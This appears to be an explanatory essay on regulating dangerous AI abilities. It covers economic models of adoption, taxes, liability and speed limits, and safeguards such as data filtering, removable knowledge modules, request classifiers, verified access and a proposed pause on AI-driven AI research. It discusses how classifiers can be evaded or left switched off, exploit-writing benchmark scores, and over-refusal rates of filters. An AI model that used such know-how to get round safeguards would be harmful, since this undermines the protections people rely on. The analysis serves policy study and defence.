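In the model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, in many sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman call this event a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

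Waiting for this information is useful because adoption can be hard to undo. After a disaster, sectors using the new technology want to return to the old one, but some can't. Schools might be an example, since it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even if they turn out to harm learning. A sector that can't switch back keeps causing damage, which grows as the technology improves because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

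A planner acting for the whole of society should let a sector adopt the new technology only if its potential damage is below a threshold, L:

(L − α) / (ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | how well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| q | logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's | 0.5 |
| μ | current belief that a disaster is coming at all | 0.2 |
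| λ | yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 0.1 |
| η | chance that a disaster traps a sector using the new technology | 0.5 |
| ρ | yearly discount rate | 5% |
| g_N | yearly growth of the new technology's quality | 3% |
| g_O | yearly growth of the old technology's quality | 1% |

In the example, the new technology is about 1.65 times as good as the old one. If the sector's yearly output is 1 with the new technology, it is about 0.61 with the old one, so adopting adds about 0.39 a year. The chance that a disaster strikes in a given year and traps the sector is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Adopting is therefore worthwhile if the loss from being trapped would be less than about 39.3.

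Part of that cost is the old technology's output, which is worth 15.2 today and which a trapped sector gives up for good. That leaves 24.2 for the damage the sector does beyond the value of what it produces. This excess grows by 3 per cent a year and the planner discounts it at 5 per cent, so an excess that starts at 1 a year has a present cost of 50. The planner can therefore accept a starting excess of 24.2 / 50, or about 0.48 a year. Adding the sector's output of 1 gives a threshold of about 1.48.

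A sector whose potential damage is 1.3 times its output should adopt the new technology now, while one whose potential damage is twice its output should wait. If ten years pass without a disaster, the estimated probability that one is coming falls to about 0.08 and the quality gap widens to 0.7. Both sectors should then adopt the technology, because the threshold rises to potential damage of about 3.1 times output.

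Faster progress can be a reason for more caution. If the new technology grew by 4 per cent a year instead of 3, the threshold in the example would start at 1.24 instead of 1.48, because the damage in a trapped sector would also grow faster. According to the abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), this result holds only if damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. If damages stay fixed as the technology improves, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

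Acemoglu and Lensman give an illustration that assumes an initial 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. In it, the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. They acknowledge that the true values of the inputs are very uncertain, so these figures are no guide to how long an actual restriction should last.

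### Why the same tax for every sector can fail

Companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this, but the right tax differs between sectors:

tax on a sector = μλη × (damage to society − damage to the sector's own companies) / (ρ − g_N)

Damage is measured relative to the new technology's quality, which in this example equals the sector's output. A sector should adopt the technology now if its potential damage is below a threshold of 1.48, and wait if it is above. Suppose medicine could do damage of 1.3, all of which would fall on the companies involved. Security companies, which sell hacking tools, could do damage of 2 but would bear only 1.1, because most of the victims are outsiders. Medicine should therefore adopt now and security should wait. Without a tax, both adopt, because companies compare only the damage they would bear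 themselves with the threshold.

The formula gives a tax of zero for medicine and 45 per cent of output for security, which is enough to keep security companies from adopting. A uniform tax can't produce this outcome. A tax of 10 per cent of output lowers companies' threshold from 1.48 to 1.28, which makes medicine drop out, but security stays in until the tax reaches about 19 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can reach the best outcome only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own companies.

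Sector-specific taxes require a regulator to know a great deal about each sector. A simpler alternative is what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors below a chosen level of damage may use the new technology freely and the government bars the rest from using it until a set date. In the example, the government could bar security companies for a little over four years, by which time the threshold would have risen to 2 if no disaster had struck. Some sandbox always improves on having no rules if companies in every sector bear less than the full damage and the sectors are otherwise alike. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone.

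Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if the most dangerous sectors are the ones whose companies have least to lose, the best uniform tax stops every sector from adopting AI until the same date, which has the same effect as a general pause. A government that can't distinguish between sectors therefore has to choose between delaying AI in medicine and letting security companies use it.

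### What changes if growth depends on adoption

These results assume that the new technology improves at the same rate however many sectors use it, so barring security companies from using it doesn't slow its improvement for medicine. The appendix extends the model to sectors that differ in how well the technology suits them and how likely they are to be trapped, and to fixed and small damages, but growth doesn't depend on adoption in any of these extensions. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, by contrast, the loss of one group of buyers slows the technology's improvement for everyone else.

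Neither version of the paper reports how other sectors would fare if barring one sector slowed the new technology's growth, so the estimates here are inferred from the formula. Suppose growth slows by a fifth, from 3 to 2.4 per cent a year, as it did in the earlier illustration when a use with 40 per cent of demand was banned. If no disaster ever comes, the present value of another adopting sector's output falls by 23 per cent, from 50 to about 38.5 times its current yearly output. Banning a use with 2 per cent of demand would slow growth by 1 per cent, to 2.97 per cent a year, and reduce the present value of another adopting sector's output by about 1.5 per cent.

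However, slower growth also reduces the damage a trapped sector does, by the same 23 per cent if the disaster strikes now. In the example, the threshold rises from 1.48 to 1.63, so a sector with potential damage of 1.6 no longer has to wait. Barring the most dangerous sector would make the technology less valuable to the others but safer for them to adopt. The gain in safety depends on damage growing with the technology's quality. If damage were fixed, slower growth would be a reason to let fewer sectors adopt.

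A planner would consider a sector's contribution to growth as well as its own damage. The planner might let a sector adopt AI even though its damage is slightly above the threshold, because its purchases pay for improvements that other sectors use. The case for such an exception would be stronger for coding than for companionship. The exception would make sense only if the faster growth were worth the additional risk.

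The model also has no leakage, because a sector does damage only if it uses the new technology itself. With a shared AI model, some of the harm from hacking could come from uses that remain legal. Suppose medicine's use of AI to repair software causes a fifth of the damage that security companies would have done. Medicine's total damage is then 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.7, above the threshold of 1.48. The planner would have to delay medicine's use of AI too, or find a way to remove the hacking ability from the AI models that hospitals use.

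Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed a constant rate of learning partly for simplicity. They also say that early adoption might increase the risk or teach people more about it. Their model leaves out choices about how a sector uses the technology. If regulation could prevent misuse while still allowing other uses, faster adoption could be best.

### The case for liability over bans

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more sceptical of bans. In Gans's model, a fixed number of scientists choose which of two competing versions of a new technology to improve, and either version may be harmful. People learn whether a version is harmful only by using it, so a ban on use also prevents them from finding out whether the ban is necessary. For example, if people initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a version is harmful, and half of all sectors use it for a period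 without harm, their estimate falls to about 11 per cent, whereas it stays at 20 per cent if nobody uses it.

Gans compares four policies for a version that has proved harmful, starting with the least effective:

1. a ban on research to improve it
2. a ban on using it
3. a tax on its users equal to the harm
4. liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens.

To see why research bans come last, suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a version's value, while the harm from using that version stays at 15. After one round the version is worth 10 and does more harm than good, but after two it is worth 20 and should be used. A research ban prevents the second round and lets people keep using the harmful version. A ban on use stops the harm, but it gives scientists no reason to improve a version that nobody may buy. A tax of 15 deters people from using the version while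 it is worth 10 and still rewards scientists for raising its value to 20.

Liability does at least as well as a tax on the version known to be harmful, because it also covers the untested version, whose harm is still uncertain. Gans assumes that a regulator can tax only proven harm, whereas companies that expect to pay for future harm have a reason to consider it in advance. The tax can also lead too many scientists to work on the untested version, speeding up its development before its dangers are known. Gans finds that the best tax is therefore sometimes less than the full harm of the harmful version, or even zero.

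This ranking depends on improvements being able to make a harmful technology worth using. If the harm in the example were above 20, the second round would not make the technology worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for bans would be stronger. The same is true if harm grows in proportion to quality and always exceeds the benefit, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's main case.

Hacking tools seem closer to that case, because a better tool also lets criminals do more harm. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the user is anonymous or the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Gans accounts for companies' limited ability to pay by capping their liability at what the technology earned, and still ranks liability at least equal to the tax. But for a large enough disaster, that cap would leave most of the harm uncompensated. Liability looks more suitable for medical software, where the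 companies are known and a typical error harms a limited number of patients.

Gans assumes a fixed number of scientists, which also rules out most side effects. Under this assumption, when a ban ends research on one version, all its scientists move to the other, so total research doesn't fall. The stem-cell and wartime cases show that this doesn't always happen.

### When weak rules for one sector backfire

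A restriction on a sector often applies to the companies that adapt a general AI model for that sector, but not to the model's developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard for these companies alone can make their products less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, a general developer makes a product safe up to some level, and then a specialist can make it safer. They divide the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In their numerical example,

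developer's profit = developer's share × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

and the specialist's profit has the same form. With equal shares and no rules, each adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each earns about 0.19.

Suppose a regulator requires specialists to reach a safety level of 0.40, and the revenue shares stay equal. The developer can then add nothing and rely on the specialist to do all the required work, so the product's final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The specialist's profit falls to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer saves its costs and earns 0.20, slightly more than before. With equal shares, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 has a similar effect.

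The fall is smaller in Laufer and colleagues' own example, where the companies renegotiate their shares of revenue after hearing about the rule. A standard of 0.49 reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some standard slightly below the unregulated safety level will lower safety. Standards at or above that level can't have this effect.

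Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist a level of 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do the same.

Weak standards backfire because the developer moves first and can count on the specialist to add the missing safety. If the specialist couldn't do this, it would leave the market, and the developer would lose the revenue. Medical companies, for example, may be able to add checks on a model's diagnoses but not to remove its knowledge of hacking.

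A rule for one small sector is also less likely than a rule for all sectors to make the developer stop investing in safety, because the developer would still earn money from safety in the unregulated sectors. But if it did stop, those sectors would get a less safe AI model with no standard to protect them. This is another kind of side effect, in which a restriction changes the safety of other uses instead of their speed.

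### Limiting speed instead of sectors

A government can also avoid choosing between sectors by limiting how fast the whole technology grows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a single company that decides each period how far to scale up a technology, through development or wider use, and can't scale back later. Both the company and the regulator learn about the dangers as the technology scales up and as time passes, but the company may know more.

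The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and sets that pace as the maximum. It revises the maximum as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a scale of 10 in the first year and plan to allow 20 in the second, but keep the limit at 10 if the first year brings bad news. The company may expand more slowly without penalty.

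Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better outcome in the worst case, whatever the company privately learns. The proof assumes that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. If such a company chooses to stay below the limit, its caution is good for society, so a regulator doesn't need to know why it slowed down.

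When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this speed limit is also the only rule that provides the same guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. Developers can therefore rely on the rule staying in place, although the limit it sets changes with the evidence.

A speed limit is fully effective only if it covers competing developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) finds that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so its restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would.

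Koh and Sanguanmoo's economic model has one technology and no sectors. Limiting the scale of a general AI model would slow both its medical and hacking applications. A government could instead limit how fast each sector adopts AI, much as a regulatory sandbox does, but the shared AI model could still become better at hacking.

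## Removing or blocking one dangerous ability

A rule that keeps security companies from using AI doesn't change the model that hospitals use, which may still be able to hack. Developers can try to remove this ability during training, or leave it in the model and block requests to use it. Governments can also ban a harmful use of the ability, whatever the model can do.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

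Data filtering works because a model can't reproduce facts it was never trained on. It is difficult to find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions of harmless ones.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text related to biological weapons. A program first searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of all documents. A small language model could then check the rest and discard only those that seemed dangerous. The two stages together used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. For most of the training, however, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word search had flagged, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

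They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data and compared them on questions about harmless knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the items that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had only minor effects on general tests, including high-school and college biology.

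The filtered models also resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much training in absolute terms.

A model can still use knowledge that was filtered out of its training data if it can look it up. The filtered models did well on biology questions that came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining dozens of papers.

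A similar experiment at Anthropic had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, on a test where guessing scores 25. They measured the remaining ability relative to guessing:

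ability kept = (score with filter − chance) / (score without filter − chance) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed a third of the measured ability. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. When Chen and colleagues set the filter to remove more, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

The two results are hard to compare because Anthropic's unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it answered half of the original questions correctly. The filters also removed different material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents published with new models often leave out how much data the developer filtered, which makes filters difficult to compare across companies.

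Anthropic's experiment also showed that a filter's measured accuracy can be misleading. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers, programs that sort documents into harmful and harmless, on documents written by an AI model. The best classifier scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained without any filter. Real documents were probably too different from the AI-written ones used in the test.

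Companies already use data filtering despite these uncertainties. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI reused its weapons filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, for a model it released for download. Filtering has been the preferred safeguard for AI models of biology, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data.

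### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A document filter has to keep or discard an entire article, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. If it keeps the article, a model can learn more from that paragraph than one might expect. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some French from occasional French phrases in the English web pages it was trained on.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. In one version, the model reads a filtered token but doesn't learn to predict it. In another, a blank marker replaces the token. Their models were too small to do anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous ability, while keeping knowledge of biology.

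They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well

For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical articles as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. (This doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much computing power as the original training.)

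The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on questions from American and Indian medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or in subjects less related to medicine. In free-form answers to patients' questions, the token-filtered models were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. When Rathi and Radford varied how much text they removed, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

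If this result holds for larger models, a precise filter can separate two subjects as close as medicine and biology. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, even relative to unfiltered models of the same size, which is encouraging. But exam questions mostly test recall. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters is too weak to show whether it could.

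### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the model

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user. But a vaccine laboratory needs the virology that a developer wants to keep from the general public, and training a second model for the laboratory would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get many versions of a model from one training run.

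Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The output of a layer is

output = general part + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …

where each m is 1 if the developer switches the module on and 0 if not. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the general part learns from only some of these papers. Virology knowledge therefore collects in its module, and switching the module off removes most of it. With four modules, the developer can offer 16 combinations of subjects from one model.

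The most realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. Removing the module for a subject worked about as well as filtering that subject's text out of the training data, and the model did nearly as well as an ordinary one on general text. Tests with seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, gave similar results.

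A simpler test on children's stories shows how much of a subject a model can learn without reading about it. Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one at different stages of its training. A model trained without stories on one topic did as well on that topic as an ordinary model that had completed 65 per cent of its training. With GRAM the figure was 61 per cent. The other stories had taught the model most of the language it needed, so leaving out one topic couldn't bring the figure close to zero.

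Modules have a clear advantage over filtering when a developer can't label all the dangerous text. With only half of the data labelled, models trained with ordinary filtering reached 85 per cent on the subjects they were supposed to lack, and GRAM reached 60 per cent. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested a related method on Wikipedia's biology articles, offers an explanation. Once some parameters specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those parameters too. For the same loss of biology, that method also lost less general ability than filtering out biology articles alone or filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science as well.

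The cybersecurity result is less relevant to hacking than it appears. The module learned from research papers, while ordinary program code stayed in the general part. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted more papers, not whether it could find a flaw in a program. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in any of the models it sells.

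### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking ability

The best evidence on hacking comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it had to reduce the model's hacking ability first.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed during this training that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

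Moonshot then tested its models on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, giving K3.1 Pro three attempts to produce a working exploit for each. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
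| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The scores allow an estimate of leakage:

leakage = (81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 0.83

Removing the security material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the progress.

This calculation may understate what the cuts achieved, because scores can't rise above 100 per cent and the last tasks are usually the hardest. With the cuts, the share of tasks that the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. One way to allow for this is to replace each score with the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, which gives more weight to gains near the top. The scores become −0.69 for K3, 1.45 for K3.1 Pro as released and 2.25 for K3.1 Pro without the cuts. Leakage then falls to about 73 per cent, which is still most of the progress.

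Maier concludes that offensive ability emerges from general training data. This fits the earlier evidence that practice at debugging improves a model's performance on security tasks, but the comparison can't prove it. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the already pretrained K3, so the cuts didn't remove any security text from K3's pretraining data. The filter may also have missed some security material in later training. Some of the leaked progress could therefore come from the remaining security data rather than from general coding. A developer that filtered its data from the start of pretraining might block more of that progress.

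K3 was also already fairly good at hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a different test of exploit writing, and outperformed the open model that was best at hacking in June 2026. A model that starts with this much knowledge may need only general practice to use it better.

The harm to related abilities is even less certain. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. It evidently still codes well after the cuts. But the comparison with and without the cuts covers only exploit writing, so we can't tell whether the cuts made the model worse at coding or at repairing the flaws it finds.

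Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, not to remove the ability entirely. The cuts achieved that aim on Moonshot's own test, where K3.1 Pro would otherwise have overtaken DeepSeek's model. But they did little to limit the hacking ability available to the public, because anyone who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can download a rival model that scores higher.

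### Which abilities developers can separate

The medical and hacking results probably differ more because of the subjects than because of the filters. A medical exam tests facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as which drug treats a given infection. A model that wasn't trained on those facts can't easily work them out from biology. Writing an exploit also requires some special knowledge, but a model can learn much of the rest from ordinary programming practice, as described earlier.

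O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which requires no particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Hacking is harder to classify because it is partly knowledge and partly skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it among the cases where it is still unclear whether filtering can work.

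A filter strict enough to stop models learning to hack would probably have to remove a lot of material on debugging and systems programming. Models would then be worse at repairing software, which is the main defence against hackers. For subjects like this, a developer can reduce leakage only by accepting larger side effects. The trade-off is better for weapons knowledge, as long as the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere.

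Even weapons work may become harder to separate from general abilities. Making a pathogen requires planning experiments and correcting mistakes, which are general skills. If models become good enough at finding and combining published research, it will matter less that they lack the relevant facts. Tests so far have mostly consisted of questions for models to answer, so they would not detect this change until it was well under way.

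### Filters on requests

A company that runs a model on its own computers can leave a dangerous ability in place and screen for its use, usually with a classifier that reads the request, the answer or both and stops the exchange if it looks harmful. This doesn't affect the model's other abilities, but the classifier stops some harmless requests by mistake.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can produce a large number of mistakes. Suppose that people send a model 1,000,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1 per cent of legitimate ones blocks 95 of the first kind and about 10,000 of the second. The share of blocked requests that are actually harmful is

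95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99% of blocked requests are therefore legitimate. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

Such a filter stops about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so it does more good than harm only if an average harmful request would cause more than 105 times as much damage as refusing an average legitimate one. An attack that shut down a hospital would easily meet that standard, but a prank on a school website probably wouldn't.

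Published error rates for filters on weapons requests are lower than those in the example. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter cut the success rate of attempts to obtain forbidden answers from 86 to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate it would wrongly stop about 3,800 of the million requests. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, or about 500 in a million.

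These rates would probably be worse for security. Anthropic measured them on a sample of all requests to its models, very few of which have anything to do with weapons, whereas many security requests would look like an attack. A question about why a program crashes on a certain input reads the same whether the sender wrote the program or wants to break into it.

Anthropic also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. In a preliminary test, it caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous questions and stopped no harmless ones. But the test used only a few hundred artificial questions. If 300 of them were harmless, the classifier could wrongly stop almost 1 per cent of harmless questions and still, by chance, have made no such mistakes in the test. At that rate, it would wrongly stop nearly 10,000 of every million harmless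 requests. Chen and colleagues' experience with artificial documents is another reason not to rely on a result like this.

People can sometimes evade any of these safeguards, so a filter will usually do worse against determined attackers than in routine tests. A filter also protects only the accounts the company applies it to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters on these chats were off for eleven months. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would not have depended on anyone switching on a filter.

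### Verified access and limited release

AI companies can reduce wrongful refusals by letting professionals prove who they are and then applying looser rules to them. A company might ask security researchers for evidence of where they work, or ask a laboratory to show that it has permission to handle dangerous organisms.

In the example, suppose verified professionals send 80 per cent of the legitimate requests and the company stops filtering their requests. The number of legitimate requests wrongly stopped falls from about 10,000 to 2,000. But if 10 of the 100 harmful requests also come from people who passed the check, the filter catches 95 per cent of only the other 90, or about 86. About 14 harmful requests then get through instead of 5. Verification is the better policy unless a harmful request that gets through does more than about 840 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a legitimate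 one.

This favours verification for ordinary security work but makes verification riskier for work related to weapons that could kill thousands of people. For that work, a company would need much stricter checks, such as inspecting a laboratory in person, and could accept that fewer people would pass. Checks are also easier for a large security company, which can document what it does, than for a student or a volunteer who maintains a free program and may have nothing to show. Attackers often target software that volunteers maintain, so excluding those volunteers would weaken defence.

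Developers can combine verification with the training methods. A developer using GRAM could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge but that trusted users can connect to a database containing it. Someone who got past the checks on ordinary accounts would then find little dangerous knowledge to extract. Neither arrangement is likely to work well for hacking, because a developer can't put general programming skill in a separate module or database without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

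A company can also limit the release of the whole model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and The Next Web reports that the company has another model it doesn't plan to release at all. A limited release doesn't need a filter to recognise harmful requests, and it gives the selected organisations time to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool.

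The side effects are larger than those of a filter, because people outside the group lose all of the model's abilities, not just the dangerous one. A hospital outside the group that wanted the model for diagnosis would have to use a weaker one. Holding back one company's model also probably delays wide access to hacking ability by months rather than years. Even with the cuts, Moonshot's models went from solving a third of its exploit tasks to four fifths in a single update.

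### Banning a purpose instead of an ability

Laws can restrict what people do with AI without changing any model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, began with bans on eight practices, which took effect in February 2025. They include manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and using physical features to infer someone's race, religion or politics. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

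The other four bans show most clearly that the Act targets purposes, because each leaves a similar ability available for something else.

| Prohibited practice | Similar use that the ban leaves alone |
|---|---|
| Inferring the emotions of workers or pupils | Doing so for medical or safety reasons |
| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | Recognising a phone's owner from images that the owner supplied |
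| Predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality | Helping a person assess a suspect on the basis of verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, under certain conditions |

Most of the bans cover selling a system for the prohibited purpose as well as using it, so they remove the market for products designed for that purpose. They should have few side effects on other research, because a company that can't sell software for judging employees' moods can still improve the same software for hospitals. But the prohibited ability may keep advancing, since work for one kind of customer can improve products for another, as the Chinese surveillance contracts showed. That matters little if the law's aim is to protect employees from their employers, because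 employers still can't lawfully use the software.

Rules on how AI is used work better for identifiable companies than for anonymous hackers. An employer that monitors workers' emotions also has to install cameras and act on the results, which employees can notice. Most countries already prohibit breaking into computers without permission, so a law against doing it with AI would add little unless it also applied to the companies that supply the tools.

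Purpose also depends on facts that are unavailable to a model. A security tester and a criminal may run exactly the same attack, but the tester has the computer owner's permission. A court can examine the tester's contract with the owner, while a request filter can check only the text of the request, and developers apply a data filter before either person has asked for anything.

A ban on an ability would apply regardless of intent. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model that solved more than half of the tasks on Moonshot's test. It would allow Kimi K3, which scored 33.3 per cent, but not K3.1 Pro, even after the cuts. Unless Moonshot found a way to remove far more hacking ability, it would have to withhold the entire model, including everything it can do for programmers, engineers and financial analysts. The law would also need a test that remained valid once developers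 knew that release depended on a low score.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, but it doesn't ban any particular ability. Developers can choose among filtering the training data, blocking requests and limiting release. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research or for military purposes, so work on a prohibited use can continue in those systems and feed back into commercial models.

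## Pausing only the use of AI to improve AI

A ban on using AI for a particular purpose is easier to enforce when only a few organisations can use it that way. This is largely true of using AI to develop the most advanced AI models, because only a few companies have enough chips to do so. The extreme form of this use is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research.

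Some of the people who do this work want a way to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so.

### Why AI research differs from other uses

AI research improves the general models that diagnostic software and companionship apps draw on. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, it raises the quality of the shared technology, which benefits every sector that buys it. Stopping this research could therefore slow progress in medicine, law and engineering at once, even though the research brings in little revenue of its own.

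Using AI to improve AI is also unusually dangerous because an AI that is better at AI research might produce an even better one, which a better hacking model doesn't automatically do. People could then have too little time to understand or control the results.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

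That allows a rough estimate of the side effect. If the earlier rate of progress was 1 and the later rate is 2, AI's help in research accounts for between 0.5 and 1 of that 2. Removing it would slow the shared technology by 25 to 50 per cent. With the dependence of 0.6 assumed earlier, other uses would lose 15 to 30 per cent of their progress, compared with 12 per cent under a ban on a use that makes up 40 per cent of demand. The estimate relies on one company's models and a guess about dependence. It also leaves out any gains to other uses from the resources a ban would free.

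### Millidge's case for a narrow pause

Millidge thinks those gains could outweigh the losses at first. The proposed pause would cover AI research, chip design, coding for AI and training on very long tasks that teach general strategic skills. Biologists, mathematicians and ordinary programmers could keep using AI, and developers could keep building specialised models for them. Companies now spend heavily on data and practice tasks for automated research, and could spend that money on biology or materials science instead.

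Millidge accepts that the benefit would not last, because general models would improve more slowly without RSI. Suppose that without a pause, biology advances at 10 units a year at first, and this rate grows by 30 per cent a year as AI gets better at improving AI. With a pause, the freed resources immediately raise the rate to 15, where it stays. Biology would be further along with the pause than without it for nearly three years, and further behind after that. If the rate without a pause doubled every year, the advantage would last only about 13 months.

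The advantage would last longer if RSI left scientists short of computing power. Millidge expects companies pursuing RSI to outbid everyone else for chips, so scientists would benefit little from the better models while the race continued.

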